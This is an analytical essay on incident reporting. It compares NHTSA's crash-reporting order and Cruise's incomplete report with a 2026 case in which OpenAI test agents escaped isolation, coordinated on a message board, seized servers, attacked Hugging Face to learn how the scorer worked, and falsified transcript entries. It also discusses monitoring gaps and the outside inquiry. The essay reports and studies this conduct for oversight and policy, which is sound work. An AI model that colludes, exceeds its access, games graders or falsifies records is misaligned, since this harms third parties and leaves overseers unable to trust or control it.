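NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) applies only to the companies it names. The first version named 108 companies (Inside Global Tech, 2021), and by May 2026 the order named 106, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer, accelerate and brake but require a human driver to stay fully engaged. A company must report a crash if either type of system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

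NHTSA has amended the order three times. The table compares the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which was in force when the Cruise crash happened, with the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which still applies.

| Event | From May 2023 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
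| Air bag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, but only for automated driving systems |
| Less serious crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |
| Nothing to report that month | A report confirming this | No report |
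| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has materially different information |

The deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash, and an unverified allegation in a news story or lawsuit counts as notice. The company then fills in a web form about the vehicle, the road, the damage and any injuries, and writes an account of what happened before, during and after the crash. It must file an update if it later learns materially different information for one of the main fields. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

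NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the reasons for the 2025 changes. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and made errors more likely. NHTSA accepted these complaints, partly because its own follow-up often began several days later and because most companies contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway.

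The amendment dropped the monthly "nothing to report" statement, which makes it harder to check whether a company's reports are complete. If a company stated that it had no crashes in March, a police report could refute it. Hiding a crash is still a violation, but an outsider who finds no report for March can no longer tell whether the company looked for crashes and found none. Consumer Reports (2025) complained that the amendment did little about underreporting, though it had feared worse because one of President Trump's transition teams had reportedly recommended scrapping the programme.

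In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), most of the fourteen comments supported keeping the order, and the agency plans to turn the order into a regulation. Without a regulation, the duty to report will lapse in April 2028, three years after the last amendment. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

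### What Cruise told the authorities

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The car had not detected her underneath it and was trying to pull over, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

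The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a videoconference without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging did not play because of technical difficulties. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day and then filed its one-day report. Neither that report nor the ten-day report on 11 October described what the car did after it first stopped. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November.

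Cruise also failed to give state regulators a full account promptly. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (1 December 2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* quotes the judge's conclusion that Cruise had failed to give the commission a full account from 3 to 18 October, and reports that the commission criticised Cruise for not providing the video quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence. Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

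Cruise had offered to pay the CPUC $75,000, but the commission asked in a ruling why it should not pay more, such as $7,500 for each of the fifteen days. On 20 June 2024, the commission approved a settlement for that larger amount, $112,500, according to *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024).

NHTSA signed its consent order with Cruise on 26 September, with a civil penalty of $1.5 million. The consent order does not explain how the parties calculated the penalty, but it almost exactly matches what Cruise would owe at the maximum daily rate in the 2025 order for 31 days on the first incomplete report and 23 days on the second.

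The consent order records only NHTSA's assertion that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the reports. But in a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report* (Shepardson, 2024) dates the agreement to 14 November. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year term. They gave Cruise credit for cooperating, publishing the findings of an internal investigation, and ensuring that the employees responsible no longer worked there.

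### The second record

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, according to its announcement (quoted in SFist, 2024). The written reports described a real collision and stopped at a plausible point, so nobody could have found the gap just by reading them. The video was better evidence because the camera recorded the crash as it happened, without anyone choosing which events to include.

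Cruise supplied that video, so NHTSA still depended on the company to send a complete copy. A company more determined to deceive might have sent a shorter clip. But that would have been risky after a crash on a public street, because the pedestrian and anyone who saw or treated her could have contradicted the clip.

The form asked for "post-crash details", so a report that left out the dragging was plainly incomplete. If the form had asked only for a description of the collision, Cruise could have argued that its report was accurate and complete.

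As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that the problem went beyond one crash, but the consent order does not mention any outside check of the reports Cruise left unchanged.

### What the reports have led to

NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of safety defects. Its older reporting rules were poorly suited to giving early warning, because companies had to report deaths only when somebody had alleged a defect, they filed quarterly, and they did not have to identify which vehicles had automation. Under the Standing General Order, NHTSA expects to receive 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It estimates that an analyst will need about 15 minutes for three-quarters of them and an average of two hours for the rest.

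NHTSA's 2026 notice states that the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but does not give the number of investigations or of the recalls that followed. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the reports often reveal defects or mostly confirm what NHTSA has learned elsewhere. The Cruise case does not settle this. NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise's driving system, and Cruise recalled its cars, but the consent order does not attribute either action to the crash reports, and NHTSA would probably have heard about such a serious crash without them. NHTSA could make the programme much easier to judge by listing the reports that prompted each investigation.

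NHTSA also publishes the data as downloadable files, updated monthly, that outsiders can use for safety analyses. Some commenters asked it to make the database more useful for research, like its other crash databases. NHTSA replied that research is not the database's main purpose but that it would consider better ways to present the data. For now, anyone who wants to compare the safety of two companies has to get a crucial figure from another source.

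### Forty crashes or ten

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from the crash reports alone.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 1 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 4 | 10 |

Fleet B crashes two and a half times as often per mile as fleet A, but a newspaper that had only the first row might call fleet A four times as dangerous. The difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance, because if both fleets had the same underlying rate, fleet B would have ten or more of the 50 crashes only about 1% of the time.

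Adjusting for mileage alone does not make the comparison fair, because some companies learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. Suppose fleet A consists of robotaxis and fleet B of privately owned cars with Level 2 driver assistance. Robotaxis usually have many cameras and sensors, so their operator learns of crashes quickly and in detail. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer of a Level 2 car may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and may not learn that the system was switched on. If fleet B's manufacturer hears of only half its crashes, a reported rate of 10 per million miles means a true rate of 20. A manufacturer that installs better recording equipment can therefore make its own safety record look worse, because it learns of more crashes. Companies also have no duty to seek further details after reporting a crash.

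The reporting thresholds differ too. Fleet A's operator must report a collision that causes $1,500 of damage and hurts nobody. Fleet B's manufacturer must report such a collision only if an air bag deploys or the car hits someone such as a cyclist. If 30 of fleet A's 40 reports concern such minor damage, only the other 10 are comparable with fleet B's reports, which gives fleet A a comparable rate of 1 crash per million miles.

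NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems. But only 2,810 of the reports for automated driving systems concern crashes serious enough for the five-day deadline, so Level 2 systems have more reports if minor crashes are excluded. Neither comparison accounts for mileage.

Changes to reporting thresholds can also create false trends. Since June 2025, a robotaxi operator no longer has to report most cases in which another driver bumps its stationary car and causes less than $1,000 of damage. A fall in its reports after that date might only mean that it has stopped reporting such bumps.

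Duplicate reports, by contrast, raise the count. Before the 2025 amendment, a carmaker, a software supplier and an operator might each report the same crash. They can still do so if they have different information. A company's updates also appear as further versions of its original report. If three of fleet B's ten reports describe crashes already in the data, removing them lowers its reported rate from 10 to 7. NHTSA adds an identifier to link reports of the same crash, but it may be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly.

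Redactions make it harder for outsiders to identify duplicate reports. NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day, and removes the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. The company may also have withheld part of the written account. Two reports of minor collisions in one city in March could describe the same crash or different ones.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, argues, as consumer advocates do, that the data cannot by themselves show the relative safety of these systems. NHTSA agrees, but refuses to require companies to report mileage because it does not intend the programme to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. Under the consent order, it required Cruise to report mileage for each postal code every 90 days.

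NHTSA's refusal is easier to defend for Level 2 cars, whose manufacturers may not know when owners switch the system on. Robotaxi operators presumably know how far their cars drive. Reporting one monthly mileage total per city would probably take them less time than filing a single crash report, and would make the public data much more useful.

### Burden and secrecy

Carmakers have objected to the time the reports take. In comments on the programme, their trade association said its members made about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2021). In 2026 it questioned NHTSA's estimates of the burden and asked the agency to exclude weekends and holidays from the five-day deadline. NHTSA kept the deadline, noting that companies can file early and send updates later. It also rejected one commenter's proposal to exempt Level 2 systems.

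NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work by engineers, managers and lawyers, and that the reports cost companies about $2.4 million a year in total. That averages roughly $23,000 per company, though a few large companies file far more reports than the average. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the same document NHTSA gives the time to complete the form as 30 minutes. Even five times the estimated cost, $12 million a year, would be modest for an industry of this size.

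The order lets companies claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. To withhold part of the account, a company must mark the specific words and justify the claim. NHTSA refuses to keep the other fields confidential because, it says, similar information is widely available from police and public crash databases.

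These three fields are often the most useful for finding out what went wrong. If Cruise had claimed confidentiality for the relevant part of its account, a reader of the public file could not have noticed that the account omitted the dragging. NHTSA withholds the marked information, even from state governments, until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Two state transport departments, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and Consumer Reports (2026) were among those who raised concerns about public access to the reports or checks on their accuracy.

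Some commenters wanted independent verification, including cryptographic audit logs. NHTSA replied that this would delay reports it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. NHTSA is right that companies should not wait for an auditor before filing, but it could check a sample afterwards. Each year, it could request the recordings from 100 randomly chosen serious crashes involving automated driving systems. Spending two hours on each crash would add about 3% to the time it expects to spend reviewing reports.

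### Which advantages software lacks

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death, and chose that definition partly to limit companies' discretion over what counts. An unfair rejection by hiring software involves no such physical impact, so it is harder to identify. The employer may believe that the ranking was sound, and the unfairness may be visible only across thousands of applicants. Even for vehicles, NHTSA does not require reports of near misses, so a robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything does not appear in these data.

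Crashes also create records outside the company. Police officers, hospitals, insurers and tow-truck drivers have reasons to write down what happened, and journalists may report it. Many public databases of AI incidents get their entries from such news reports. In contrast, when a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person sees only the refusal letter. The bank holds nearly everything else, so an omission like Cruise's could last for years.

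Finally, NHTSA can demand further evidence, penalise a false report, and ensure that a company fixes a defect in every affected vehicle. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such powers over frontier developers. Laws that require developers of general-purpose models to report incidents can grant some of these powers, but they cannot create outside witnesses to a harm that only the developer can see. Cyberattacks are easier to verify independently, because the victim may have server logs that the developer of the attacking system does not control.

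## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when the two companies compared their records. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board on an internal OpenAI server, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

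Outsiders know about the incident mainly from three documents. Hugging Face released a 23-page reconstruction in late July, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk and colleagues published the results of an outside inquiry that OpenAI's report had drawn on. Because the documents partly rely on each other, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

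### What the companies knew, and when

The dates below come mainly from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some unauthorised internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
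| 5 July | A second alert follows a server failure | Responders find that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuild the server; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It has told law enforcement, but does not know whose model was behind it |
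| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | It asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and begin to shut the test down |
| 20 July | The companies compare records | They link the two incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns whose agents they were |

The 27 June alert was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack. Two weeks before the breach, its staff had identified both the test and the message board. OpenAI reports that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. The company does not explain who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, whether they knew what the other team had seen in May, or what they wrote down.

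Describing this failure in its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. Only the second wording is an admission that somebody ought to have acted.

OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since some agents wrote openly about finding the message board. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident.

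The public learned about the early signs much later. OpenAI (2026) did not mention them in its first statement, on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, published by ITPro, reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study. OpenAI staff described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August, and the company gave its account of the alerts in the technical report three weeks later.

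### Matching two sets of records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could reconstruct the attacker's actions in some detail, but still did not know who the attacker was or which model had powered the attack. The agents had used real users' credentials and worked through short-lived computers and public web services.

OpenAI also had trouble identifying which agents had done what. Many of its research workloads logged in to the internal Artifactory server with the same credential, so the server's access log could not by itself show which agent had made a request. OpenAI does not say how much this slowed its investigators. It removed the shared credential from new workloads after the 5 July alert, but the later message board did not reliably identify authors either. Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages through the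 names agents gave themselves and by searching transcripts of each agent's reasoning and actions. By 13 July, 19 agents had published keys for signing their messages, but they had signed only 429 messages out of more than 70,000.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials, and learned that it had already revoked two while responding to an attack on its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its investigation.

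The credentials alone would have been suggestive but not conclusive, because some of those the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. The name of OpenAI's server and the agents' storage account were also in Hugging Face's records, which is much harder to explain by coincidence. OpenAI had no control over those records.

The companies might have made the match sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only to ask about its own data, and Hugging Face's public notice did not list the servers or accounts it had seen. If Hugging Face had already found the server name and shared it that day, OpenAI could have stopped the test before 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. Victims have good reasons not to publish such details while an attacker may still be active, but they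 could share them privately with companies that run large numbers of agents.

Even the victim's reconstruction had gaps. In its later timeline, Hugging Face described about 17,600 actions that it was "able to recover" from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented computer for running programs. It could not have recovered actions that left no trace there.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

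METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The inquiry covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

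The inquiry's terms excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work. The inquiry is therefore evidence about what the agents did, but it offers almost no check on OpenAI's account of its own conduct. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings. However, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and the technical report does not reproduce CrowdStrike's conclusions.

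The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They also interviewed nine researchers.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected. They asked for more and soon had about 285, along with a copy of the message board containing over 70,000 messages and files. But when they sampled messages about the attack, they found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

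On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew 100 random messages and again looked for their authors. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The Wilson interval for 93 out of 100 runs from 86% to 97%, and a separate estimate of how much the transcripts had lost was consistent with the result.

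This check, like the comparison of the bank's refusal letters with its log, works only if the second record is intact. Here that record is the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the server, so agents could have deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no case where they succeeded, and thought it unlikely that deletions had made a material difference. The copy also doesn't cover a few other places where agents communicated.

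The agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They learned of the falsifications only on the third visit. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false.

OpenAI's technical report seems to conflict with this finding. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither document shows whether they do. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about it.

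The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew from day to day, but much less reliable for establishing which of two agents discovered something first.

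### Letting AI read the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves.

These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the agent analysing it did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

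GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Having a different company's model repeat some of the searches would have been a simple check. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could perhaps have run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's premises. Hugging Face had used such a model, GLM-5.2, to analyse its own logs after the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests.

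Despite these problems, the inquiry corrected an important part of OpenAI's first account. On 21 July, OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and that they had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's summary of 26 August is close to this account, though its technical report of the same day still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

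### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the inquiry. OpenAI chose a period that left out the first signs in May and the compromise of its own cluster on 19 July. Three people had six days on site to study an attack involving hundreds of agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it can decide whether to invite them back after the next incident.

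The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also redacted some information about how the main model was trained. It commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

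Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about the pressure this created. They wrote that they were conscious that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They had also agreed with OpenAI that they could describe the terms of the inquiry, and that a statement at the front of the report would tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. According to that statement, it had not. Such a statement lets readers know whether something important is missing, even if they cannot learn what it is.

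METR called the inquiry an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outsiders before its own investigation had finished, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, made staff available during a busy period, and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. The repeat invitations suggest that OpenAI wanted more than a favourable quotation.

The critics are right that "independent" overstates the inquiry's freedom from OpenAI, which chose the dates and could edit the report. But without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning, and would probably not know that some transcripts contained false entries. Other companies should copy the access to transcripts but not the limits on scope, because those limits excluded OpenAI's own decisions.

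### What an air-accident investigator could do

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and is independent of both the airlines and the regulator. Its investigators can enter the site, take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The airline must preserve the evidence until the investigators take custody of it. The board decides which questions to pursue and publishes its own finding on the probable cause, often after a year or more.

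The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer usually join the investigation because they know the aircraft best. The manufacturer can submit its own proposed findings but cannot edit the board's report. Companies have less reason to resist the NTSB's conclusions because it cannot fine anyone and people suing for damages cannot use its report as evidence.

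An investigator with similar powers could have questioned the OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June and obtained the messages they sent. She could also have extended the inquiry to May after learning that the message board had begun then. Wijk and colleagues could do neither, regardless of what the law required OpenAI to report to the authorities.

METR had published a proposal for such inquiries in late July, before its own inquiry began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with outside researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. Under the proposal, the researchers could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They would also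 examine whether the company's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests that the basic facts could be published first, after a narrower inquiry.

The inquiry at OpenAI provided transcripts and interviews but not the model or the training data, and nobody outside the company has checked OpenAI's claims about training. OpenAI reports that during a training run that contributed to the main model, tampering with the test environment became more common and unauthorised communication between agents became more serious. If so, OpenAI may be right that changes to training will help, but an outside researcher would need the training records to confirm it.

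Under METR's proposal, companies could still refuse an investigation, whereas an airline cannot refuse one by the NTSB. But a public body would need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies or for small groups such as METR. A year-long investigation might also finish after the company had replaced the model. The quick first report that METR suggests, followed by a longer inquiry, would help with the delay, and a legal power to demand evidence would make both stages more credible.

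### Records that would settle the open questions

| Open question | Record that would help to answer it | What is known about the record |
|---|---|---|
| Why did staff let the test continue on 27 June? | The alert, their notes, and the messages they sent | OpenAI has published only a short account |
| What did agents do before 7 July? | Earlier transcripts and the first message board | OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July |
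| What happened between 13 and 19 July? | Transcripts and server logs from those days | OpenAI has published a timeline; the inquiry did not cover this period |
| Which agent did what, and when? | A separate login for each agent and a time for every action | Many agents shared a login before July; OpenAI gave the inquiry exact times for only 20 actions |
| Did false entries reach the graders or monitors? | The logs as those systems received them, and a copy from a system the agents could not reach | OpenAI says they did not, but has not published the logs |
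| What exactly did OpenAI tell the agents to do? | The full instructions | Wijk and colleagues summarised them |
| Why did the main model behave this way? | The model and its training records | OpenAI has the model in restricted storage |

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) also pointed out the missing instructions and reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked about them. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that companies can adapt. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' instructions clearly told them to use only the intended method, so publishing the full text would probably not change the overall picture. But it would let other researchers repeat the test and see whether different wording makes an attack less likely.

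Most of the records in the table probably still exist, and OpenAI could let an outside investigator see them without publishing them. Hugging Face could help by comparing OpenAI's timeline with its own logs line by line, including any entries that OpenAI cannot explain.

A few gaps in the record may be permanent. If OpenAI did not record which agent was using a shared login at a given time, a later investigator can only infer it from other evidence. Before starting a test like this one, a company should give each agent its own login and set up timestamped logging of its actions to a system the agents cannot reach. It should also require staff who continue a test after an alert to record their reasons and send them to whoever handles the next alert.

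## Laws that require reports of frontier AI incidents

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after the two companies compared records, but US law probably did not require it to. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law that generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Some laws that are not specific to AI can apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

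California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline, and what starts it | Recipient | Public access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | A "critical safety incident", usually involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from records requests; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
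| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours from learning of the incident | The new state office, DIGIT | No duty to publish individual reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident"; the code of practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days from learning that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
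| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | A "serious incident" | 15 days from becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No duty to publish | Set by member states |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), it takes effect at the beginning of 2027, sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law, and defines an incident in essentially the same way as California's.

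The contents of the reports differ a great deal. California's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The law does not require the form to cover the date the company discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from then. Developers that have signed the EU's code must report the chain of events, the harm and an analysis of the causes. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

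### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

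OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below the law's catastrophic threshold. The only remaining ground for requiring a report is deception. Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts, and the exception for tests may not apply because the test they were taking measures hacking, not deception. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception was serious enough to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

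*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta likewise write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The officials' reading is defensible, though it is odd that 700 agents can attack a company on their own initiative without triggering a law about the loss of control. The New York and Illinois laws probably would not have required a report either, because a shorter deadline doesn't matter if the event falls outside the definition.

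Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of their controls, even if no one was hurt. The event would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI and the state could have had much the same argument.

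OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU's reporting duty has therefore already had more effect than California's, even though lawyers disagree about whether it applied in this case.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face attack caused any of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The code of practice explicitly gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but signing is voluntary.

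*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article in Lawfare, argues that EU law required a report of this attack but may not require a report of the next one. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and only a small share of the agents in this attack ran on a commercial model. If all of them had run on the unreleased research model, OpenAI could have argued that the attack involved no model the Act covers. The Commission might have disagreed, but it would first have had to win that argument. Whether a model is on the market seems a poor basis for a reporting duty, since the victim's position would be the same either way.

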